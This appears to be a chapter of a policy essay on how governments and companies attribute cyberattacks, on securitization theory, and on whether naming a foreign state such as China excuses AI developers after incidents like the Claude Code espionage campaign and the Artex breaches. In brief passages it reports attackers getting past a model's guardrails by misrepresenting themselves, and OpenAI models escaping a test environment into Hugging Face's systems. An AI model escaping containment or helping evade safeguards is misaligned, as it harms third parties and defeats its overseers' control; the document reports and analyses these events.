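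If the victim knows that blame will hurt the attacker, it should always accuse. If it knows that blame won't, it should accuse only when silence would be worse for it. The public may be angry at a government that does nothing, but an accusation that doesn't hurt the attacker can make the victim look weak or provoke the attacker.

Often the victim does not know, either because it cannot attribute the attack convincingly or because it cannot tell whether blame would hurt. It then has to go by *v*, its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Let *g* be what it gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* what it loses by blaming an invulnerable one, and *n* the cost of silence. Accusing is better when

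*vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* > −*n*, which rearranges to *v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 4, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1. The victim should accuse if it thinks the chance that blame will hurt is above 50 percent. If the story then reaches the newspapers and *n*, the harm from staying silent, rises to 4, the threshold falls to 20 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the attacker.

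One surprising result is that a victim rarely gains by getting better at tracing attacks. An attacker that blame cannot hurt will attack even if the victim can trace it. The victim has to make attacks less rewarding or blame more painful.

Edwards and colleagues use the game to explain why Syria did not immediately accuse Israel of destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. In their account, Syria knew who had done it but had no good way to respond. In 2016, by contrast, the public outcry over the stolen Democratic emails grew until the US government blamed Russia, even though President Obama doubted that shaming would have much effect on Moscow.

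These explanations are plausible but easy to construct afterwards. Nobody can observe what Syria would have lost by staying silent, so almost any decision can be made to fit. The game also has only two players, and the victim in it never blames someone it knows to be innocent. In practice, another party, such as a security company, can often announce the culprit whether or not the government wants it to. That gives the government more to lose by staying silent, while the company has no duty to retaliate.

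### Why companies name states

Companies often name a culprit before governments do. CrowdStrike, which the Democratic National Committee had hired to investigate its breach, blamed Russia in June 2016, about four months before the US government did. Eichensehr (2018), in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, finds that private accusations are often faster and more detailed than official ones, and sometimes cover attacks that governments would rather not discuss. Companies also tend to publish indicators of compromise. Three other security companies examined CrowdStrike's evidence and agreed with its conclusion.

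Some companies do not name governments publicly. Dragos, which protects industrial equipment, refuses to. Its chief executive said that naming them had no value for customers and that a mistake could raise tensions between states. The Russian company Kaspersky described the work of an "Equation Group", widely believed to be the US National Security Agency, but never named the United States.

Publicity is a major reason why some security companies name states. A security company cannot easily prove that its products work, because a customer who was never attacked looks much the same as one who was well protected. It can, however, show its skill by publicly analysing a sophisticated foreign operation. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) argue in *A tale of two cybers* that public threat reports are therefore mainly marketing, and that companies choose cases with unusual techniques, important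 victims and notorious attackers.

They tested this on 700 reports published between 2009 and 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. They looked in particular at attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and charities, who can seldom afford expensive security products. Only 82 of the 629 company reports, or 13 percent, discussed such attacks, and only 22, or 4 percent, made them the main subject. Eight dealt with the targeted use of commercial spyware, which governments around the world were buying.

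The choice of culprits was skewed too. When companies attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases (88 percent). The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

These numbers are small, and the 88 percent applies only to attacks on civil society. China, Russia and Iran may well be the worst offenders. The independent centres also have their own bias, since their purpose is to defend civil society. But they found many attacks by other governments, which the companies seldom wrote about. A legislator who learned about hacking only from company reports would probably overestimate the share carried out by America's rivals.

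A company can be right in every accusation it publishes and still give a misleading picture by leaving out other cases.

### When the accuser made the tool

An AI developer that reports misuse of its own model has many of the same incentives as a security company, along with some of its own. It is less embarrassing to be outwitted by a foreign intelligence service than by an amateur. A dramatic case can also advertise the model's capabilities, or support a policy the developer wants, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun alleged in Anthropic's case.

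On the other hand, the developer has to admit that its product helped the attackers, which CrowdStrike did not have to do when it wrote about the Democratic National Committee breach. Anthropic could have banned the accounts, told the victims and the authorities, and published nothing. It also does not attribute every case to a state. It named no government sponsor for GTG-10007, and a company that only wanted to blame Beijing would probably have been less careful.

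A developer's claim is also harder to check. When CrowdStrike accused Russia, its competitors could examine the malware and the server addresses, but Anthropic's rivals could not examine Anthropic's logs. The developer also decides which logs to describe, and the logs may contain evidence of its own mistakes, such as warnings it missed.

Microsoft was in a similar position after the 2023 breach of its cloud. Without the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation, the public might have heard much more about China than about Microsoft's errors. No such board has examined the Claude Code case, and nobody seems to have counted AI developers' misuse reports as Maschmeyer and colleagues counted those of security companies. So it is hard to say whether developers favour cases with state culprits when they choose what to publish.

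### The Artex breaches

In late 2026, companies, government agencies and anonymous officials discussed the same hacking campaign but differed in how openly they named a culprit.

A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 as a free tool to help organisations test and improve their defences, but hackers soon adapted it for attacks. It uses AI agents to automate steps of an intrusion that used to need a person, and relies entirely on outside AI models. According to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), it typically launches many attacks on known flaws that the target has not fixed.

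The engineer withdrew the code on 8 October, but modified copies and a paid edition were still in use in November, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The article also reported that one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the computer of whoever ran it.

Companies were the most willing to mention China. In October CrowdStrike said that a China-linked group had used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents and American semiconductor and defence companies. On 25 November Microsoft said that both state-sponsored and criminal groups were using Artex, including Salt Typhoon, the China-linked group that the US government had blamed for breaking into American telephone networks two years earlier.

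The official warnings were more reserved. In its notice of 13 November, the FBI referred to "malicious actors". On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, said it had responded to numerous incidents involving Artex and similar tools at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but it named no victims or country.

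On 4 December The New York Times, citing unnamed US officials, reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used Artex in several breaches of the US government. According to IANS's summary of the report, *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), the hackers had got into a system at the Agriculture Department, an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information, and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which police across the country use to look up wanted people and stolen property. The Times had reported in November that early signs in the intelligence breach pointed to China, and officials were now "more confident".

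The Times could not establish how serious the breaches were, or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier campaigns. By that evening none of the affected agencies had said publicly who was responsible. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the CIA and CISA had declined to comment and that the White House and the FBI had not immediately replied to Reuters. Constantin's article, published on 6 December, still described the attribution as the view of officials speaking to the newspaper. Calling the hackers "China-linked" is also a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered the breaches.

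Anyone could download Artex, so its author's nationality is weak evidence of who used it. Its methods may not reveal much either. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive hacking tools, said that users of such tools gain speed but lose stealth and depth. They therefore leave more traces, but many groups using the same tool may leave similar ones.

The agencies may not have named a culprit because the evidence was incomplete. Officials can be "more confident" than they were in November without being confident enough to accuse China. CISA's alert was also meant to help defenders, who needed to know about the tool more urgently than about its users. The CIA, itself a spy agency, would also be an odd victim to cite when condemning espionage.

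Diplomacy may also have mattered. President Trump held a summit with President Xi Jinping in November. In a Fox News interview shortly beforehand, he said "We spy on China; they spy on us," and added that he thought America did it better. He had dismissed the recent disruptions with "It's life." These remarks treat hacking as normal behaviour between rivals rather than as a national emergency. Voters who accept that view are less likely to blame the government for not naming a culprit.

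The same administration was willing to accuse China in other cases. When the Justice Department seized the Chinese contractor group's domains in August, it and the FBI publicly named the group as QTFY and called it state-sponsored. The seizures required a court's permission, so they already had evidence they could present to a judge. They may have lacked such evidence for Artex, or they may have had it and preferred not to spoil the summit, and no public information settles which explanation is right.

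Anonymous officials can warn the public and put pressure on Beijing, as an open accusation would, without publishing evidence or committing the government to a response. The White House can also disown the claim if it proves wrong. But the officials may have spoken because they disliked the president's relaxed attitude, not as part of a plan.

Democrats in Congress used the news to demand better defences. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, called it "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA after job cuts and almost two years without a Senate-confirmed leader. The committee's Democrats also asked Congress to extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. These demands had little to do with export controls or the safety duties of AI developers. But they came from the opposition within a day or so of the story,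 so they are weak evidence of what the government will eventually do.

### Denials and counter-accusations

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington, responded to the Artex story by saying that China opposed spreading disinformation for political purposes and using cybersecurity to smear China. Liu also called for countries to work together to write new rules on AI and cybersecurity.

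China has answered such accusations in much the same way for years. *Cyber Attrition*, a paper on the Mercatus Center's website, reports that after the 2015 personnel breach China called speculation about its role neither "responsible nor scientific" and later proposed an international code of conduct. When the United States seized the domains in August 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the American statement "lacks evidence", according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Lin then accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and of preparing for destructive attacks on Chinese infrastructure.

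In 2023 Microsoft and the governments of the United States and its closest intelligence allies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into American critical infrastructure. They later added that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. In three reports published in 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called the story an American invention. The centre argued that the activity looked more like the work of a criminal ransomware gang, and that American spy agencies and security companies had blamed China to get money from Congress and preserve the agencies' surveillance powers. It also pointed to leaked CIA software that could insert text in Chinese and other foreign languages into malware so that another country would be blamed.

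China's claim that the campaign was invented is very unlikely to be true. Several governments and a number of competing companies would all have to have made the same mistake or told the same lie. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal also reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, and that the Americans present understood the remarks as a warning about Taiwan. The charge about motives has some basis, since Egloff and Smeets list bigger budgets among the things agencies can gain from an attribution, and Maschmeyer and colleagues found that companies use threat reports as advertising. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that agencies or companies invented the campaign, and the existence of software for planting clues doesn't show that anyone used it here.

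Its demand for evidence is more reasonable. In 2015 a United Nations group that included China, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but did not agree on how much evidence that required. The American and British governments have since said that international law does not oblige them to publish any. Eichensehr notes that China and Russia have a selfish reason to demand evidence, because they learn something about how their accusers work from every disclosure, and a strict rule might mean fewer accusations. She still favours requiring accusers to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check their claims.

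Such a rule would also apply to China. Rupp (2024), in *Striking the Right Balance*, observes that Russia and China now make public attributions, and argues that any state that does so should explain and justify its decision. A rule for states would not cover a company like Anthropic, which would have had trouble meeting Eichensehr's standard when it attributed the Claude Code campaign.

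## How an incident becomes a national-security matter

A government can blame a hostile state for an intrusion and still treat it as routine. Countries spy on each other constantly, and most cases end in a few charges or nothing. The displacement argument holds only if officials and the public also come to see the incident as a danger to the nation, serious enough to justify steps they would normally reject. Political scientists call this process securitization.

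Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In it, a speaker with some authority tells an audience that something they value faces a threat to its survival, and that protecting it requires setting aside the usual rules. Suppose a president tells Congress that Chinese hackers with AI agents could destroy the American economy, and asks for the power to shut down any AI service without a court order. The theory calls the president the "securitizing actor" and the economy, which is under threat, the "referent object". Congress is the audience, and the shutdown power is the exceptional measure.

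The president's speech is only a securitizing move. It succeeds if Congress accepts the claim, and Congress may well refuse. For Buzan and his colleagues, the claim needs enough support that leaders could justify an emergency measure, even if they never adopt one.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that successfully portraying something as a threat to the state's survival shows that the portrayal was persuasive, not that the threat was real. In October 2002 the American government persuaded Congress to authorise a war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist, and the British government won a similar vote in the House of Commons in March 2003. Warnings about pandemics before 2020 were sound but mostly failed to persuade.

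Wæver generally preferred the opposite, desecuritization, which returns an issue to ordinary politics, where people can argue about it and compromise. He warned that states might invoke security to expand their power without good reason.

### Problems with the theory

Critics have complained that the original theory is vague about the audience. Thierry Balzacq argued in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) that persuasion depends on the speaker's standing, the circumstances and what listeners already believe. Balzacq also distinguished moral support, which the public can give, from formal support, which only a body with the power to authorise a measure can give, and a speaker may have one without the other.

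Critics also say the theory pays too much attention to speeches. Officials can turn an issue into a security matter without trying to persuade anybody, just by handling it as one, for example by moving the files to an intelligence agency.

It is also hard to say what counts as exceptional. President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign hacking in April 2015, and his successors renewed it. American sanctions on hackers therefore rest on emergency powers but have become an ordinary policy tool.

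Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum adapted the theory to computers in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). They found three habits in how people talk about computer security. Speakers describe chains of failure in which one attack brings down power, banking and transport, although no such disaster has happened. They connect the danger to everyday experience, such as a stolen password, so ordinary users feel both threatened and responsible. They also defer to technical experts, whose advice then seems politically neutral even when the experts have something to sell. Hansen and Nissenbaum's main case was Estonia in 2007, where attacks overwhelmed the websites of banks, newspapers and ministries during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial.

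### Threats and risks

Officials can take a danger seriously without treating it as an enemy attack. Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and "Riskification"* (2012), an article about climate policy, distinguishes threats from risks. A threat comes from outside and may destroy its target, so the response is to defend against it. A risk is a set of conditions that make harm more likely, and the response is to manage those conditions, usually indefinitely.

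The Claude Code campaign can be described as a threat from a Chinese group, which calls for stopping that group, or as a risk that anyone might misuse a coding agent, which calls for testing safeguards and monitoring accounts. Export controls mostly fit the first description and safety regulation the second. The displacement argument can therefore be restated as the claim that naming a state makes officials talk about an AI incident as a threat when they might have talked about it as a risk.

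Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found some support for that in American texts. They labelled passages in 25 documents and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, using codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20 percent of the labels and "militarization" under 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentioned China 696 times, "regulation" made up about 3 percent and "militarization" about 11 percent.

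People who wrote about adversaries hardly ever wrote about regulation in the same passage. Passages coded as regulation overlapped with those coded "risk" 66 times and with those coded "adversary" once. "Risk" was about 4.5 times as common as "adversary", so on that basis alone one would expect about 15 overlaps between regulation and "adversary". Militarization overlapped with "adversary" 18 times, when about six would be expected by the same reasoning.

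This is a correlation in a small sample that the researchers picked themselves. A national-security commission will write about rivals and armies regardless of recent events, and the researchers did not examine how anyone's language changed after an incident.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also give a reason to doubt the displacement argument, which is that a government can use a threat to justify binding duties on domestic companies. A government that fears China might order AI companies to guard their models better against theft, which would keep the models away from criminals too. One that fears biological weapons might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still prefer to manage AI as a risk and eventually through ordinary politics, though they concede that risk management can make people feel permanently insecure.

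### The language of AI policy in three places

A larger study, *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026), examined why governments that all talk about "safety" regulate AI so differently. It compared official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

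They moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. From these pairs they built a network for each jurisdiction and measured which terms had the most connections and which were connected to other well-connected terms. To find the words most closely tied to "safety", they used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

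Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 1 if the two words only appear together and 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance.

In the EU texts, "safety" was closest to "health" (0.52), and the best-connected terms concerned certification, such as "conformity assessment". Guo and Zhang concluded that the EU treats AI as a product that needs approval before sale. In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), and the best-connected terms were areas of use such as education, employment and finance. They took this to mean that the United States treats AI as a system to be improved, with different risks in each sector. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24), and the central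 terms concerned labelling and controlling generated content.

The American result is much weaker than it looks. "Safety" appeared in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and the two together in 14. The published scores imply that there were only about 2,010 American windows, compared with about 7,400 for the EU. The two words would appear together in about two windows by chance, so 14 is 6.7 times as many, and the score is ln 6.7 divided by ln(2,010/14), or 0.38. But a 15-word window that moves one word at a time counts each mention of a word 15 times, so "robustness" probably appeared only once, next to "safety". "Reliability" also appeared in 15 windows and shared 12 of them with "safety", so both findings may come from one list in one sentence. The European link with "health" is much better supported, since "health" appeared in 975 windows, which means at least 65 mentions.

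Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe how officials mean to govern, which may differ from what they do. Part of the American evidence also describes a policy that no longer exists, because President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. Guo and Zhang assume that all three jurisdictions have securitized AI, although much of what they analysed looks more like Corry's risk management. Their findings suggest that the same incident could lead to different policies in Brussels, Washington and Beijing, but Guo and Zhang did not examine any incident.

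### One intrusion, four culprits

Suppose an intruder uses an AI coding agent to break into an American chemical company through an unpatched server and copies the formula for a new coating. The official response would depend heavily on who the intruder was, even though the company would lose the same formula in every case.

| Culprit | What seems to be under threat | Who takes charge | What stays secret | Main measures available |
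|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | The nation's security and its technological lead | Intelligence agencies, FBI counterintelligence, diplomats | Much of the evidence, to protect informants and intercepts | Sanctions, expulsions, charges, export controls, retaliation |
| A criminal gang | The company's property and its customers | Police and prosecutors | Less, because prosecutors need evidence they can use in court | Arrests, extradition, seizure of servers and money |
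| An insider | The company's secrets and its trust in its staff | The company, then perhaps the police | Whatever the company can keep out of court | Dismissal, a lawsuit, prosecution |
| An AI agent acting against instructions | Anyone who uses the product or, in some accounts, humanity | The developer, with no obvious lead agency | Technical details that the developer considers trade secrets | Withdrawing or retraining the model, testing rules, liability |

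Whoever was behind the intrusion, someone has to patch the server, and the developer has to find out why its safeguards did not stop it. Blaming a foreign state gives the government more options without taking any away. If officials then overlook the developer, the reason is politics or limited attention, because the law does not make them choose between pursuing the state and pursuing the developer.

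An agency that classifies the evidence about an incident may also hide what went wrong at the developer, but a foreign state's involvement does not always lead to such secrecy. The Cyber Safety Review Board publicly criticized Microsoft over a breach that Chinese state-backed hackers had carried out.

The categories also overlap in practice. An insider who is working for a foreign intelligence service belongs in the top row. Criminals can cause a national crisis too. In 2021 a ransomware gang attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, and the shutdown led to fuel shortages and panic buying across the American Southeast. The scale of the damage was enough to make the attack a national-security matter, whether or not a hostile government was involved.

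The nearest real example of the last row is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI's staff had lowered the safeguards. *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach* (Sen, 2026) reports that when President Trump was asked about allegations that OpenAI's tools had breached other companies, he said his administration was reviewing AI and possible controls on it. With no foreign state to blame, he was at least willing to discuss controls at home, as the displacement argument would predict. But he added that he was making sure the United States stayed in the lead, so rivalry with China can evidently enter the discussion even when China isn't blamed for the incident.

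### The hearing of 17 December 2025

A month after Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code campaign, two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security held a joint hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud services. The transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), is the best public record of how American legislators understood the case.

All four witnesses came from industry and had a commercial interest in the advice they gave. Logan Graham ran Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Royal Hansen was a security executive at Google. Eddy Zervigon's company sold encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and Michael Coates invested in cybersecurity start-ups. Representative Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, admitted that many members felt "really unqualified" to discuss the subject. His remark shows the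 deference to experts that Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum described.

Nobody questioned the attribution to China. Graham repeated that Anthropic had high confidence in it, and gave much the same reasons as his colleague Jacob Klein had. Anthropic's November report had blamed a "Chinese state-sponsored group", but Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored it.

The supposed victim also changed, so that espionage against organisations in several countries became, in the terms of the theory, an attack on the nation. Graham's written testimony described the targets as about thirty systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may have been American, but Anthropic had said the US government was not among the victims. Coates nevertheless wrote of targets "across the United States". Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, said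 the Chinese government had launched an AI-powered attack "against our country". Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States and the West. None of the witnesses corrected them.

Ogles used the strongest language. He compared AI with the nuclear arms race, spoke of "the existential threat that China poses" and said that if Congress got this wrong, "we are screwed". The threat he named was China, which members of the committee had been warning about for years, and the Claude Code campaign gave them fresh evidence for what they already believed.

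Just after saying in his opening statement that Congress must make sure security keeps pace with the adoption of new technology and deal with risks before they cause serious harm, he added, "This is not about slowing innovation." He was reassuring listeners that oversight and rapid development could go together, not rejecting every rule. By the end of the hearing his position was less clear. He wanted "guardrails to protect Americans", but shortly afterwards warned against "impediments and guardrails" that might delay a medical cure.

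Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, worried more openly about falling behind. "If we slow down, everyone else is going to keep going," he said, adding that AI was moving too fast for Congress to regulate.

Most of the requests were for ordinary measures:

- Graham wanted Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. He also wanted better channels for sharing intelligence about threats, and more AI tools for defenders.
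- Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, asked for a ten-year extension of the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Coates and Hansen supported renewing it.
- Zervigon asked for money and earlier deadlines to replace vulnerable encryption, which would presumably help his company.
- Coates recommended clear rules, and software contracts that disclose which AI models a product uses and where they came from.
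- Bennie Thompson complained in a written statement that CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year.

Export controls also came up repeatedly. Thanedar and Magaziner attacked President Trump's recent decision to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China, and Coates shared Magaziner's concern. Ogles said only that what to share and what to hold back was probably not a question for a public hearing. Graham praised the Trump administration's efforts to expand AI infrastructure and security testing, and called keeping the American lead in computing power "equally critical". In a later written answer about quantum computing, Graham called limits on China's access to computing power "the single most important structural safeguard we have".

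Safety regulation got much less time. Magaziner pressed Graham on why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the campaign. He then asked what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate safeguards, and suggested a national baseline. Hansen answered by describing Google's voluntary security framework. Magaziner's time was up, and no one returned to the question. LaMonica McIver, another Democrat, asked about the dangers of unregulated AI after a presidential order against state AI laws. Coates replied that the country needed clear rules but should avoid a patchwork of them. In written testimony, Graham supported "light-touch guardrails" under which large developers would disclose their tests and how they manage risks.

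Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, submitted a statement arguing that the Department of Homeland Security, which her colleagues wanted to strengthen, was itself using AI to watch immigrants and suppress dissent. She saw the department as a threat to people's civil rights and called for limits on both the government and AI developers.

The securitizing move succeeded only in part. Members of both parties accepted that China had attacked and that the danger was urgent, which may be enough to meet the looser test set by Buzan and his colleagues. But they were easy to persuade because they already saw China as the main threat. They were also a weak audience in Balzacq's sense, since two subcommittees can give moral support but cannot authorise much by themselves. LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that nobody proposed concrete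 legislation. Ogles ended by suggesting a bipartisan working group, which falls well short of an emergency measure.

### Blame without emergency, and emergency without blame

The Artex breaches of late 2026 were more like a national emergency, because the victims included American intelligence and police systems and the hackers worked fast. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reported that Vapor Panda, the group CrowdStrike had linked to China, compromised 140 sensitive targets in 11 days.

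The officials who blamed China for the American breaches did so anonymously, and the president had spent months playing down Chinese hacking. Asked in May about Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American infrastructure, Trump replied, "Well, you don't know that," then conceded that it was very possible (Defense One, 2026). Liptak, in *Trump downplays Chinese election interference*, described how the president blamed China for the largest theft of election data in history, then shrugged it off five days later on the grounds that America did the same. In November, Trump suggested that a hack of the FBI might usefully expose what he calls the Russia "hoax" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Trump says FBI hack might expose Russia "hoax"*), though it is unclear whether he meant the Artex breach.

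Trump made these remarks before the officials' account of 4 December, so he was not responding to it, but they show that the person best placed to declare an emergency had little interest in doing so. CyberScoop noted that his own cyber officials had been insisting that the country could not tolerate such hacking and had to deter it. When the president and his staff disagree in public, people have good reason not to treat a claim as urgent. By early December the Artex case, then only days old, had led to warnings to defenders and demands from Democrats, but no known exceptional measure against China.

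The June 2026 order that forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models was the most drastic of the three government responses, and the only one that looks exceptional. Yet its reported trigger was a way around a model's guardrails, and no public account identifies an attack that anyone had attributed to a state before the order.

In these three cases, the strongest measure came where there was the least public blame. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, and officials may have had secret intelligence in June. But the theory's critics offer a plausible explanation. The Commerce Department was using export powers it already had, so it did not need to win over Congress or the public. Officials may still have been worried about a hostile state, since export controls exist to keep technology from rivals, but they could act without blaming anyone for an incident.

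## Whether blaming a foreign state takes blame off the developer

The displacement argument has four premises:

1. Naming a hostile state moves the perceived cause of an AI incident from the product to the attacker.
2. People choose remedies that match the cause they perceive, so support moves towards export controls.
3. Rivalry with the named state makes limits on AI companies at home look like concessions to it, which favours racing.
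4. Governments adopt these responses instead of safety regulation, when they could have adopted both.

The argument needs the first premise to mean that people blame the developer less when a foreign state is named than they would if the attacker were a common criminal or had never been identified. The premise could also mean only that people get angrier with an attacker once they know who it is, which is probably true but doesn't show that they blame the developer less. Suppose people would put the developer's blame at 70 out of 100 when nobody knows who did it. If they still put it at 70 after the government names China, the premise is false in the sense the argument needs.

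The third premise could hold even if the first is false. A legislator can think Anthropic was careless and still oppose new rules because they would slow American companies down.

### Two reactions to one disclosure

On 26 November 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, and two subcommittee chairmen asked Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify at the December hearing. They wrote that the Claude Code campaign showed what a well-resourced state group could do with American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse". According to CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign*, they also commended Anthropic for disclosing the campaign and called it "a significant inflection point".

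This is close to what the first premise predicts. If strong safeguards failed, the attacker's skill and resources must be the explanation. But the chairmen relied on Anthropic's own disclosure and press reports, and no outsider had published an assessment of the safeguards. The attackers got past them partly by lying about who they were, which doesn't take the resources of a state.

In its press release, the committee wrote that the Chinese group had carried out an autonomous attack "against the U.S. company". In fact, the group had used Anthropic's product against about thirty other organisations. The wording may have been a slip, but it presented the supplier of the tool as the victim. Garbarino had already told Bloomberg that if "the bad guys" were going to attack with AI, the country should use AI in its defences, a view that treats AI companies mainly as a source of help.

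The tone has more ordinary explanations. The chairmen were inviting witnesses, and politicians who want companies to disclose misuse have good reason to thank one that does. The chairmen also asked how AI companies, as well as policymakers, could respond. And they might have been just as polite if the culprit had been a criminal gang.

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, drew the opposite lesson from the same disclosure. He posted "Guys wake the f up" and warned that AI would "destroy us" unless the country made regulating it "a national priority tomorrow". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the post along with a reaction from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California. Wiener, who had spent two years on legislation to make large AI developers test their models for catastrophic risks or at least disclose their safety practices, complained that the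 industry was still pushing for a federal ban on state AI rules.

Neither Murphy nor Wiener mentioned China in the remarks that Common Dreams quoted, although Anthropic had named it. Both wanted rules for AI companies, so a public attribution does not stop everyone from thinking about regulation. But Murphy did not accuse Anthropic of doing anything wrong, and Wiener explicitly exempted it from his complaint about the industry. Their reaction therefore counts more against the second premise, that remedies follow the perceived cause, than against the first.

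Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta but reportedly preparing to leave, objected to Murphy's post. He accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture means a company gets the government to write rules that serve it, such as rules its competitors cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

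Anthropic may have a motive, since it supports some regulation and can afford compliance costs that would hurt a small competitor. But the incident was a poor choice for a campaign against open models, because the attackers used a closed model running on Anthropic's own service. The obvious rules to draw from it would apply to Anthropic first. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released many of its models for anyone to download.

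Later evidence makes the study's general claim much easier to believe, though it doesn't prove every detail of Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, had refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", but outside researchers have since found the files of several attackers who used Claude Code in real break-ins.

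LeCun's complaint also conflicts with the displacement argument, because he feared that a story about Chinese hackers would produce more safety regulation, while under that argument it should produce less. Both effects could occur in different audiences. In this case, the three chairmen who praised the safeguards were Republicans and the two politicians who called for rules were Democrats, so their earlier views on regulation may explain most of the difference in their responses.

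### Companies that hoped a state would excuse them

Companies were blaming foreign governments for their security failures long before AI agents existed. In 2017 hackers stole data on millions of Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Its former chief executive told a Senate panel that an employee had failed to install a patch. Knake (2017), in *On Corporate Data Breaches, Blame the Victim*, noted that Equifax was also hinting that state hackers were responsible, as if to ask "who can stop the Chinese?"

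Knake thought the company should be liable no matter who the hackers were. Arresting them would not return the data, and punishing one group would not deter the next. He cited *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, an American case about a soda bottle that exploded in a woman's hand, in which a judge argued that responsibility should fall "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards". The bottler could make safer bottles, and having to pay would give it a reason to do so. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should answer for weak safeguards even when a foreign spy service exploits them, because the developer can fix them.

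That is an argument about what the law should do, and people may still excuse the company. Regulators did not excuse Equifax, which agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million. But the United States charged four Chinese military officers with the theft only in 2020, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the government had named China first.

Lawyers mostly doubt that blaming a foreign state helps a hacked company much. *Rise Of Nation-State Hacks Doesn't Give Cos. A Free Pass* (Kochman, 2019) reported that attorneys on both sides of lawsuits over hacks thought attribution probably wouldn't matter if the company's defences had been poor. At a security conference in 2026, Mike Egan, a partner at the law firm Cooley, described clients who wanted to name a government because they thought it would show that nobody could have stopped the attack. He called this a misconception. Once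 a government is named, customers who had thought they were dealing with an ordinary breach start asking what North Korea will do with their data, and the story stays in the news longer, according to Channel Dive (2026).

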